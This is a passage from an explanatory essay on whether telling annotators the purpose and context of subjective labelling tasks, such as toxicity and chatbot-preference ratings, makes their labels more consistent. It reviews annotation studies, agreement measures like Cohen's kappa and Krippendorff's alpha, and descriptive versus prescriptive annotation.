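# Does telling annotators the purpose and context of a subjective labelling task make their labels more consistent?

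## The advice to explain the task, and how consistency is measured

Data annotation means labelling texts, images or other items so that researchers and companies can count them or use them to train and test computer models. Some labels, such as the language of a sentence, have a clear right answer. Others are subjective, meaning that informed, careful people can disagree about them, for example over whether a comment is toxic or which of two chatbot answers is more helpful. Much language technology depends on subjective labels, including chatbots and the filters that remove posts.

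Annotators, the people who attach the labels, are often crowdworkers who do small paid jobs online. They learn most of what they know about a job from its task brief, which contains the question, definitions, examples and any other information they are given. This information is often limited. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, describe minimal context as a long-standing habit in the field, one that treats context as irrelevant to how annotators decide. The obvious remedy is to explain more. Annotators who understand the job should agree more with each other, and with their own earlier labels when they see the same item again. This is a reasonable hope, but "consistent" can mean several things, and labels can become more consistent in one sense without doing so in another.

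### What one comment leaves out

Suppose an annotator has to mark comments as toxic or not toxic, and this one comes up with nothing around it:

> They should have put him down years ago.

The comment is blunt but harmless, perhaps even kind, if "him" is a sixteen-year-old dog with failing kidneys, but it reads very differently if "him" is a local councillor. The surrounding text, meaning the conversation or document the passage came from, would show which is meant, because the post above would name the dog or the councillor.

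Source information (a note about the platform, publication or author) would help less directly here. Knowing that the comment came from a pet owners' forum makes the dog far more likely but not certain, since pet owners also argue about politics.

Now suppose the annotator has the whole thread and can see that "him" is an ageing striker whom fans of his own club are mocking. Nobody is in danger and nobody in the thread took offence. This still doesn't settle whether the comment is toxic, but knowing what the labels are for might help. An annotator who learns that a website will delete everything marked toxic may let the joke stand. One who learns that the labels will teach a chatbot which remarks to avoid may well mark it, since a chatbot shouldn't talk like that about anyone. The comment means the same thing in both cases, but the annotator judges it by a different standard.

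From a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, name several such problems, which look alike in the finished data. Ambiguity means that the instructions give too little information to determine the label. Impossibility means that the item lacks the information needed. Subjectivity means that the label depends on the annotator's own values, beliefs or assumptions. The missing purpose is a case of ambiguity. The missing dog is a case of impossibility, so rewriting the definition of "toxic" would not fix it. Two annotators who have the thread, the forum and the purpose in front of them may still disagree about the striker because one of them thinks jokes about killing people are never fine. More explanation will not remove that disagreement unless the designer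 is prepared to rule on it, a choice discussed under "Deciding whether the labels ought to agree".

Harvey and colleagues also list error, where an annotator does not follow the instructions, and a mismatch between the annotators and the people whose judgment the project wanted. Explaining the task better will not stop a tired annotator from clicking at random.

### Where the advice comes from

The advice, as researchers now repeat it, comes from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Huang and colleagues surveyed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have long used to collect labels. Most of the survey concerned other topics, such as fair pay, privacy and unexplained rejections of finished work. They posted it as a task paying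 $2.50, took the first 207 responses from workers in the United States, and dropped 59 as spam or incomplete.

Near the end, Huang and colleagues asked workers what would have helped with questions they had found unclear. The purpose of the question was chosen by 69.1%, context by 50.0%, and the platform that the annotations would be used for by 34.9%. (These percentages fit a total of 152 people rather than the 148 left after subtracting 59 from 207, but the difference is too small to matter.) Based on these answers, they recommend opening a subjective task with an explanation of its purpose, such as the downstream use, where possible. They add that it helps to say whether a text belongs to a longer passage or came from a specific platform.

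This is useful evidence of what workers feel they lack. Researchers seldom ask them, and a majority of more than two to one in favour of knowing the purpose is unlikely to be noise. Workers also told Huang and colleagues that clear instructions were second only to pay in making a requester seem reasonable and reliable, and 31.6% said that the difficulty of understanding a task influences how much effort they put in.

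But the survey question was too general to fully support the recommendation. In Question 30, Huang and colleagues asked workers whether they had ever met questions "where you were not sure about the correct or best answer to put". Workers who had were asked "what would have been most helpful to you in answering the question" and could tick all the options that applied. The question wasn't limited to subjective labels, so a worker could have been thinking of a toxicity task, a badly worded consumer survey, or a receipt too blurred to transcribe. Huang and colleagues report the percentages as if they concerned sentiment analysis and subjective ratings, which workers had named as confusing elsewhere in the survey.

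The options were also imprecise. One was just the word "Context", so a respondent who ticked it might have meant the rest of the thread, some facts about the author, or just a better explanation. The platform option referred to where the annotations would be used, whereas the recommendation is about where the text came from. The list didn't include clearer definitions or more examples, though one respondent volunteered that requesters "often skimp on these". If the list had included them, purpose might not have come first.

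Even a perfectly worded question could not have shown whether explaining the task makes labels more consistent, because Huang and colleagues did not compare labels collected under a short brief with labels collected under a long one. A worker who was once unsure can say what she wished she had known, but not whether knowing it would have led her to pick the same label as the next worker. More context could make annotators surer of their labels without making them agree more. For example, if two annotators are told that the comment about "him" came from a football fan site, one may think of banter while the other thinks of supporters who send players death threats. Both would have better grounds for their answers, but they would no longer agree. Huang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that giving annotators more of the text can *increase* disagreement.

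Their conclusion that explaining the downstream use "significantly aids workers" is therefore a hypothesis, though a sensible one. Later papers tend to state it a little more strongly. Fleisig and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the survey, cite it as showing that "over 50%" of annotators want more context, but the figure was exactly half. Testing the hypothesis requires labels from annotators who received different briefs and a way to measure how consistent those labels are.

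### Measuring agreement between annotators

Inter-annotator agreement is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The simplest measure, percentage agreement, is the number of items on which two annotators match divided by the number they both labelled. If they match on 70 of 100 comments, agreement is 70%.

Some matches happen by chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that how many depends on the number of labels and how evenly they are used. Two people who choose at random and evenly between two labels will match half the time, but with three labels they will match only a third of the time, so a task with fewer labels can show higher agreement even if its annotators are no more consistent. Uneven use of the labels also raises chance agreement. If each annotator gives 95% of items one label and 5% the other, regardless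 of what the items contain, they will match on about 90.5% of them, so a reported agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this by asking how much of the agreement still available beyond chance the annotators actually reached. The best known for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Pₑ is the sum, across all labels, of the share of items to which the first annotator gave the label multiplied by the share to which the second did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

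Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. It counts the pairs of annotators who agree on each item, and estimates the agreement expected by chance from label frequencies pooled across all annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the items. *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers judge ten items and match on six. Alpha is 0.095, barely above chance, because most of their matches are on the more common label. Alpha works for any number of annotators, allows for missing labels, and can treat small disagreements on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. For two annotators with simple categories and no missing labels, it is usually close to Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) calls the two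 mathematically equivalent in that case, which is slightly too strong because alpha calculates chance from both annotators' labels pooled together, while kappa calculates it from each annotator's labels separately.

Under one convention, which goes back to Krippendorff, researchers discount agreement coefficients below 0.67 and draw firm conclusions only from those of 0.8 or above. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, warn against relying on this convention because Krippendorff himself considered it only a plausible standard. They also show how much kappa depends on the mix of labels. If two annotators agree on 90 of 100 items, kappa is 0.80 when the two labels are equally common, but about −0.05 when one label makes up 95% of each annotator's answers.

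That matters a great deal here, because giving annotators context is just the sort of thing that changes the mix of labels.

### A worked example

In an example with invented but plausible numbers, two annotators mark 100 comments as toxic or not toxic, first with no context and then with the threads the comments came from. Many comments look nasty on their own, but in context most of these are about dogs or are jokes between friends.

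| | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Both say toxic | 30 | 5 |
| Both say not toxic | 40 | 81 |
| They differ (evenly split) | 30 | 14 |
| Comments each annotator calls toxic | 45 | 12 |
| Percentage agreement | 70% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50.5% | 78.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.34 |

For the left-hand kappa, the annotators agree on 30 + 40 of the 100 comments, so Pₒ is 0.70. The 30 disputed comments split 15 each way, so each annotator says "toxic" 45 times and "not toxic" 55 times. Chance agreement is then 0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.505, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or about 0.39. With context, each annotator says "toxic" 12 times. Chance agreement rises to 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.789, and kappa is (0.86 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about 0.34.

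So did context make the annotators more consistent? By percentage agreement, clearly yes. By kappa, no, and if anything slightly less.

Both numbers are correct. With context, the number of disputed comments fell from 30 to 14, which helps anyone who has to settle disputes by hand. But although the annotators agreed more often that a comment was fine, they agreed less about which comments were toxic. Without context, at least one annotator flagged 60 comments, and both flagged 30 of them. With context, at least one flagged 19, and both flagged only 5. That is a worse result for a team whose aim is to find the toxic comments.

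Di Eugenio and Glass suggest reporting a second figure alongside kappa, twice the observed agreement minus one, which ignores the mix of labels. Here that figure rises sharply, from 0.40 to 0.72, while kappa falls slightly, so reporting only one of the two largely determines the conclusion. The fall in kappa could also easily be due to chance. With 100 comments, a rough 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 without context and from about 0 to 0.7 with it. Intervals this wide are one reason James asks researchers to publish them and not just the values.

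The biggest change in the table is in the number of comments each annotator called toxic, which fell from 45 to 12. This is a label shift, a change in which labels annotators give on average, and it can happen with or without a change in agreement. If the threads had made the comments look worse, so that both annotators called 40 toxic and 30 not toxic and disagreed on the same 30 as before, the labels would have shifted while agreement stayed at 70% and kappa at 0.39. If the threads had only cleared up misunderstandings, so that both annotators called 40 comments toxic and 50 not toxic, with the other 10 disputed evenly, agreement would have risen to 90% and kappa to about 0.80, but each annotator would still have called 45 comments toxic.

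Thus, if annotators in an experiment flag fewer posts after hearing the purpose, that is good evidence that the purpose affects their labels, but it doesn't show whether the labels are more consistent.

### Agreement with oneself

An annotator can also disagree with her own earlier answer. Intra-annotator agreement is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label on a second occasion. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive and found only 56 that reported it.

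They then ran their own test. Crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, following each task's original instructions, and labelled the same items again two weeks later. In the two social tasks, workers judged whether a text was offensive and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective. The two linguistic tasks were entailment, which meant judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and anaphora, which here meant judging whether an expression refers to something. Sixteen people finished both rounds.

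| Task | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with oneself | Kappa between | Kappa with oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Entailment | 58.6% | 72.6% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 76.2% | 80.5% | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 0.04 | 0.23 |

Across the four tasks, annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time. Even the most consistent of the sixteen repeated only 81.5% of their labels, so a few careless people don't account for this. But Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked hard cases, items on which earlier annotators had disagreed a lot, and the rate would probably be lower on an ordinary batch. That choice also partly explains the near-zero kappas between annotators.

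In other recent projects, annotators varied in how consistently they repeated their own judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who returned after three days to compare the same pairs of chatbot answers preferred the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Experts who sorted sentences into categories for *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) repeated their own choices between roughly 71% and 90% of the time, depending on the expert. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters' repeat ratings on a five-point scale differed from their first ratings by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. If every change was a single point, an average of 0.33 means that a third of the ratings changed, which is close to the share that changed in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

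Self-agreement matters to someone writing a task brief partly because it limits what the brief can achieve. If each annotator has a fixed tendency on every item, say a 70% chance of calling it toxic, and answers independently each time, then two annotators cannot on average agree with each other more than they agree with themselves. If annotators repeat only three-quarters of their own labels, they cannot reach 90% agreement with each other until something makes each of them more consistent.

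A better brief might move annotators towards a common reading of the task. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) gives a hint of what that could look like. When two annotators scored the same texts for subjectivity a second time, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's old and new scores. Fixed tendencies could not easily produce that result, so the two seem to have moved towards a common reading between the rounds. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two people, and the texts included many on which their first scores were far apart.

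Self-agreement might also help to distinguish kinds of disagreement, though the first test did not support this. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that when annotators disagree with each other but are each consistent, they probably hold different and equally valid views, and that when they are also inconsistent, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. If so, supplying a missing thread should make annotators more consistent and bring their labels closer together, while annotators whose values differ should stay consistent and keep disagreeing. To test the proposal, two researchers read the items and classed each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications were not significantly related to either self-agreement or agreement between annotators. The researchers also had trouble agreeing with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. The proposal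 may still be right, but researchers can't yet use the two kinds of agreement to identify why annotators disagree.

Annotators' wavering does affect the finished data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the human ratings used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to favour answers people have judged better. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

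### Agreeing and being right

None of these measures can show that a label is correct. Artstein and Poesio compare annotators to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong about it. James adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement, and so can tight deadlines, which push people towards the same superficial reading.

Two annotators who see the comment about "him" on its own may both call it toxic, which is complete agreement. If they are then given the thread about the old dog, one may read it and change her answer while the other skims it and does not. Agreement on that comment drops from perfect to nil, but the labels have improved because one of them is now right. A designer who looked only at the agreement figure would conclude that the thread did harm and remove it.

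Consistency over time is also an unreliable guide to whether annotators understood the task as intended. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If tested twice, each may give the same labels both times, even though one or both of them misunderstood what the designer was asking.

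## Deciding whether the labels ought to agree

Fully informed annotators might still disagree about some items, such as the joke at the striker's expense. The designer can treat this disagreement as a fault and write a rule that settles it, or keep both answers as a record of what two people think. This choice comes before the task brief because the two aims need different questions, and high agreement is a sign of success only for the first.

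Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive from prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, the designer asks annotators for their own judgement, so the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs this kind of data. In prescriptive annotation, the designer chooses one belief, such as a view of what counts as hate speech, writes it into guidelines and asks annotators to apply it even if they disagree. An engineer who has to enforce a company's content policy needs labels made this way.

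Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better. They criticize designers who never choose between them, because the resulting labels neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply one standard. They examined eleven English datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach.

### The hate speech experiment

To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 adults in the UK through Mechanical Turk and randomly divided them into three groups of ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, but each group received different instructions.

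| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.90% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Be objective, disregard your own feelings, and use the detailed criteria behind a link | 93.72% | 0.78 |
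| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A short definition: abusive, and aimed at a protected group or at someone for belonging to one | 72.50% | 0.15 |

The prescriptive group agreed far more than the descriptive group, and the difference was much too large to be chance. Annotators with the detailed criteria more often picked out the same posts, and their higher agreement wasn't a by-product of a changed mix of labels. The rarer label's share, calculated from the agreement and kappa figures, was about 20% in the descriptive and control groups and about 17% in the prescriptive group.

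The control group is the most useful one for anyone writing a brief. Its question sounded objective and came with a definition, yet its members agreed with each other no more than people who had only reported their feelings, and the same posts tended to divide both groups. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. That seems right, since a definition containing the word "abusive" leaves each annotator to decide what is abusive.

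The gap would probably be a different size on ordinary data. Röttger and colleagues used only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so there were few easy cases to raise agreement in the other groups. The control group's prompt also left out both the detailed criteria and the request to disregard personal feelings, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The criteria probably account for most of the difference, because annotators who are only asked to be objective still don't know which posts the label covers.

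The researchers told the descriptive group that they wanted to understand people's own opinions and the prescriptive group that they wanted objective judgements, but they didn't tell any group how the labels would be used. The experiment therefore supports detailed rules but doesn't show whether stating the purpose helps. A statement of purpose might help less, because it leaves open cases that a detailed rule can settle, such as a slur that people use about themselves or an insult aimed at a politician. Annotators who read "these labels will train a filter that removes posts" still have to work out for themselves how strict the filter should be.

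Detailed rules can also change what the labels measure. In *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), annotators labelling toxic language agreed more when they had specific criteria. Labels made without the criteria matched each other less well, and matched the labels made with the criteria even less well, so the criteria had changed the annotators' judgements as well as making them more consistent. Even strong agreement doesn't prove that annotators followed the rules, because two people can choose the same label for different reasons, including reasons not in the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) raises this doubt after an experiment in which pairs of annotators sorted sentences into subjective and objective under twelve guidelines.

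Fleisig and colleagues also cite a machine translation paper, Popović's *Agree to Disagree* (2021), as showing that detailed instructions increase agreement, but its evidence is too weak to show that. Popović analysed two existing collections in which people had highlighted translation errors. In the larger one, user reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian, evaluators had a defined criterion, and alpha was 0.61 for changes of meaning and 0.51 for passages that were hard to understand. In the other, TED talks translated into German, evaluators had no particular criterion and alpha was 0.20. But only 11 sentences in the German collection had several evaluators, which Popović calls insufficient for any conclusion, and the two collections also differed in language and kind of text.

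In Popović's study, when words were missing from a translation, the marks of two evaluators looking for changes of meaning overlapped by only 35%, partly because some people marked each missing word and others marked the whole gap once. A line in the instructions could settle how to mark gaps. When a translation mishandled a negation or a phrase that needed rewording, evaluators often had different correct versions in mind and so highlighted different words. Popović regards much of this disagreement as unavoidable. Both judgements are plausible, but Popović did not test them by collecting new labels under better instructions.

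### The case for several answers and the case for one

Researchers who treat variation among labels as information call their approach perspectivism. Part of their case is that deciding labels by majority vote disadvantages some groups. Röttger and colleagues cite findings that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. If most of the annotators are white, the majority label reflects that tendency, and differing labels from the people who know the dialect best are treated as noise.

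Fleisig and colleagues add that annotators' unstated assumptions about context may be an overlooked source of meaningful disagreement. If one annotator imagines that the author of a comment will be banned and another imagines a mild warning, their labels may differ because they are in effect answering different questions, even if they hold the same values. So even a designer who wants to preserve disagreement has a reason to explain the context, because the remaining disagreement will then be about the comment. Fleisig and colleagues recommend telling annotators what system the labels will serve, who will use it and whether it might be used to punish anyone. They also suggest an "unsure" option.

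Under this approach, lower agreement can be the goal. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) prompted people to draw on their lived experience when rating harm on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.066 with the prompting and 0.111 without it, and the prompted ratings were more spread out on 20 of the 30 items. Both alphas are close to zero because the study sought out divergent experiences. The paper describes the drop in agreement as a failure if the aim is to apply one standard, but as the intended result if the aim is to capture the range of valid readings.

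The opposing argument is that a post either stays up or comes down, and a platform whose decisions depended on which moderator was on shift would treat its users arbitrarily. Röttger and colleagues point out that a written standard is also easier to challenge, since people can read it and object, whereas the standard implied by thousands of majority votes is hard to find. Fleisig and colleagues accept much of this. They say designers should set explicit bounds on acceptable disagreement, and that most models still have to produce a single output.

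Writing the standard is hard, though. A whistleblower's copy of Facebook's moderator guidelines ran to 300 pages, and no set of rules covers every post. Somebody also has to decide whose beliefs the standard should reflect.

A platform can make one decision about each post even when annotators disagree. It could ask a sample of users whether each post offends them, keep all the answers, and remove posts that offend more than 30%. This policy treats every post the same way, and it depends on recording the disagreement accurately. It is expensive, because a fair picture of opinion on each post takes dozens or hundreds of people. Röttger and colleagues cite a toxicity study that had 641 annotators but covered only 15 texts.

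### Three roles for people who judge chatbot answers

For human feedback on language models, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the choice differently, according to why a developer should heed annotators. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide *evidence*, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Each role calls for asking annotators a different question.

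| Role | Example question from Coyne | Is agreement a sensible test? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | "Which best fits company policy?" | Yes, along with matching the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Yes |
| Evidence about community views | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | No |
| Authority | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | No |

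If annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them at will. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened applicants partly by how often their labels matched the researchers' own. Anthropic's researchers that year let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as treating the crowdworkers as sources of evidence.

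Authority is the least familiar of the roles. Coyne compares annotators in this role to a small legislature, whose decisions count because of whom its members represent. A representative group will probably split on a question that divides reasonable people, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. Removing the members who disagree with the rest would make the group less representative, which would undermine the only reason for consulting it.

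Under Coyne's wording for this role, explaining the purpose could change the question that annotators answer. The authority question is about the system itself, so annotators know that their answers affect what it will be able to say. Someone who has been reporting whether most people would find an answer offensive, and who then learns that her labels decide whether the chatbot may give it, could reasonably start voting on whether to allow it instead. Coyne offers no data on how often this happens and calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators.

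Many briefs don't make the annotator's role clear. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a person reading this could not tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own view. The resulting labels would be a mixture of all three. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why agreement in such projects is often low. This is a guess, but adding a sentence to the brief that says whose standard to use would be an easy way to test it.

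### Telling confusion from a difference of view

Once the designer has decided which disagreements to keep, they still have to recognise them. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes and unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for individual texts. They call a text ambiguous if it lacks information the reader needs, like the comment about "him" without its thread, and polyphonic if people understand it but still hold different valid views. Their example of a polyphonic text is "I hate boomers", which is clear but is hate speech only if boomers count as a target of it. A text can be both ambiguous and polyphonic. Khurana and colleagues checked 64 papers and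 found that researchers who evaluate models on subjective tasks seldom separate the two.

A designer also cannot sort the texts into clear and ambiguous ones once and reuse the result for every task. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works, that the same text can be clear under one set of labels and ambiguous under another. For example, "I hate boomers" is clear if the question is whether the writer is expressing a negative feeling.

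One way to measure the difference is to let annotators show how unsure they are. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had crowdworkers rate the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia discussion comments by marking a range of acceptable ratings on a scale. A wide range means the annotator is unsure, while narrow ranges in different places mean that annotators disagree even though each is fairly sure. Chen and Zhang then tried two remedies with new workers: showing the comment that the rated one replied to, and adding guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements.

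Showing the earlier comment reduced ambiguity by 25.7% on the five most ambiguous comments, and the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% on the five most disputed. Comments picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when labelled again, so part of each reduction may not be due to the added information. But the guidelines produced no significant improvement on the ambiguous comments, nor did the earlier comment on the disputed ones, which suggests that each addressed a different problem. Neither reduced average disagreement across all 50 comments. The guidelines included "Demeaning or condescending statements are likely to be toxic", which helps only annotators who already agree about what is condescending.

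Another approach is to look for patterns in who disagrees. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that uses annotators' social groups to preserve systematic disagreement between groups while reducing the influence of careless or hostile annotators. Researchers can apply it to existing datasets that record group membership, because it needs no extra explanations from annotators. But groups explain only part of the disagreement. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. A sincere annotator whose view is unusual within her group may look much like a careless one.

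In preference data, mistakes seem to account for a minority of the disagreement, so a designer who blamed every dispute on a careless annotator would usually be wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read samples of disputed comparisons from two datasets and classified the causes, allowing more than one for each dispute. They found that errors in the chatbot's answers contributed to 14% of the disputes in one dataset and 24% in the other, differences in length to 38% and 44%, and ambiguous requests to 20% and 22%. The researchers were judging why other people disagreed, and they agreed with each other only moderately well (kappa was just under 0.6).

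### One comment, three questions

Suppose a football forum wants labels for a comment about a striker: "They should have put him down years ago." Twenty members have read the whole thread, so they all know "him" is the striker and not a dog.

The designer first asks, "Do you find this offensive?" Twelve say yes and eight say no. Only 94 of the 190 possible pairs of annotators agree, which is close to the minimum possible with two labels. This low agreement isn't a fault, because it shows the forum that the joke divides its members. About 60% are against it, though with a sample of only twenty the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. More annotators would narrow that range, but a stricter definition of "offensive" would spoil the survey. If nineteen of the twenty had agreed, the joke would be less divisive than it looked, or the annotators would be too alike. It would be more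 worrying if members changed their answers a week later, since they would have no settled view to report.

"Would most members find this offensive?" is a different question, because it has a right answer. If 60% of members would find it offensive and all twenty know their forum well, they will all say yes, including the eight who laughed, even though their own reactions are as divided as before.

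Coyne advises against using agreement to check evidence about community views. That makes sense when each annotator gives her own view as part of a sample. Here, all twenty are estimating the same fact, so if they disagree, some of them must be wrong. But agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, because they may share a mistaken idea of the other members. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked American Democrats, Republicans and independents which comments on political news would offend people in the other groups. All three groups predicted poorly, and Republicans did worst. In one case, Republicans expected a comment saying that Donald Trump should be in prison to offend independents, but it did not. A designer who wants to know what most members think would do better to ask a good sample of them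 the first question.

Finally, the designer asks, "Does this break rule 4?", which forbids wishing death or injury on a real person. A split of twelve to eight is now a problem to fix. It may be unclear whether jokes count, or some annotators may have taken "put him down" to mean dropping him from the team. The designer can specify that jokes count and that annotators should go by a phrase's ordinary meaning. The twenty may then converge, even if several of them think the rule is too strict about jokes. High agreement would suggest that the rule is clear, although all twenty could be misreading it in the same way. The moderators who wrote the rule can check for this by labelling some comments themselves.

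If the designer asks only "Is this offensive?", some of the twenty will answer the first question, some the second and some the third. If twelve say yes and eight say no, the designer won't be able to tell whether the split reflects disagreement among members, poor guesses about other people or a gap in the rules.

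## Telling annotators what their labels will be used for

When the forum asks its members whether a comment breaks rule 4, the question already contains the purpose of the labels. Many designers instead ask a general question, such as "Is this toxic?", and add a sentence to the task brief explaining that the labels will help a website remove posts. Huang and colleagues recommend adding such a sentence, but the closest experiment suggests that annotators who read it may not answer as if they were deciding which posts to remove.

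### Looking for features and looking for violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, examined a common shortcut in building software that judges people. For example, a school that wants to detect breaches of a dress code forbidding short skirts could pay annotators to mark which photographs show a short skirt, and have software apply the rule. That ought to give the same result as asking annotators whether each outfit breaks the code.

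To see whether it does, the researchers wrote four codes. Each listed three features, any one of which was enough to break the rule.

| Setting | Features that break the rule | What one group learned about the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting" |
| Meal | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | Whether meals are "healthy and wholesome" |
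| Pet | A dog that is large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance | Whether dogs "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces" |
| Comment | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language | Whether a text is "respectful" |

For each setting, they chose 2,000 photographs or online comments in which at least one feature was arguably present. Workers on Mechanical Turk supplied 20 labels per item in each condition. In all, 3,373 people took part, and nobody could work in more than one condition of the same setting.

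One group of workers, the feature group, answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the dog was large. They never saw the rule and didn't know the researchers would use their answers to find violations. If a worker answered yes to any question, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another group, the rule group, read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their decision.

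Balagopalan and colleagues call these conditions descriptive and normative, but they use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. They would apply the term even to the annotators who followed detailed hate speech criteria, because those annotators judged whether a post met a definition, not whether its author had broken a rule.

The rule group found fewer violations in all four settings, by an average of between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The average absolute difference between the two groups per item was about 20 points for meals and dogs and about 10 points for clothing and comments.

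These larger figures partly reflect chance. If 20% of all workers would see a violation in a photograph, two random groups of 20 workers will differ by about 10 points on average even when they answer the same question. The average signed difference is a better guide, because chance differences mostly cancel out over 2,000 items.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately, and found a significant difference between the groups for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, with clothing and dogs in between. At the threshold they used, up to 5% of items could show a significant difference by chance, so the result for comments is not evidence that the groups judged any particular comment differently. The result for meals is far too high to be due to chance. Among meals on which at least 20% of the feature group's labels disagreed, 63.3% showed a significant difference.

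Some of the gap could come from how the researchers counted violations. A worker in the feature group had three chances to flag each item, while a worker in the rule group had one. If workers wrongly tick an absent feature 5% of the time, they will flag about 14% of acceptable items (1 − 0.95³). But this can't easily explain why the rule group was also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. A worker who has just said that a dog is allowed may be reluctant to call it large, which would also lower the rule group's figures for individual features.

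### Mentioning the setting without changing the question

The same experiment came closer to testing Huang and colleagues' advice with a third group. These workers answered the same questions as the feature group, but were also told what the features would help to evaluate. Workers checking for short skirts, for example, knew that the issue was whether the clothes could be worn in an office or school.

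Balagopalan and colleagues added this group to test whether the rule group's labels differed only because its annotators had more information. What counts as "high skin exposure" depends on whether someone is at work or on a night out. If missing context fully explained the difference, naming the setting should have made the feature labels match the rule group's.

The third group's labels still differed significantly from the rule group's on average, and in one setting they differed significantly for about half of the disputed items. In the two settings with the largest gaps to close, meals (P = 0.22) and dogs (P = 0.08), the third group's labels weren't significantly different on average from those of workers who had heard nothing about the setting. Each of these settings had 2,000 items, so a large average effect would probably have shown up, although the result for dogs is compatible with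 a small one.

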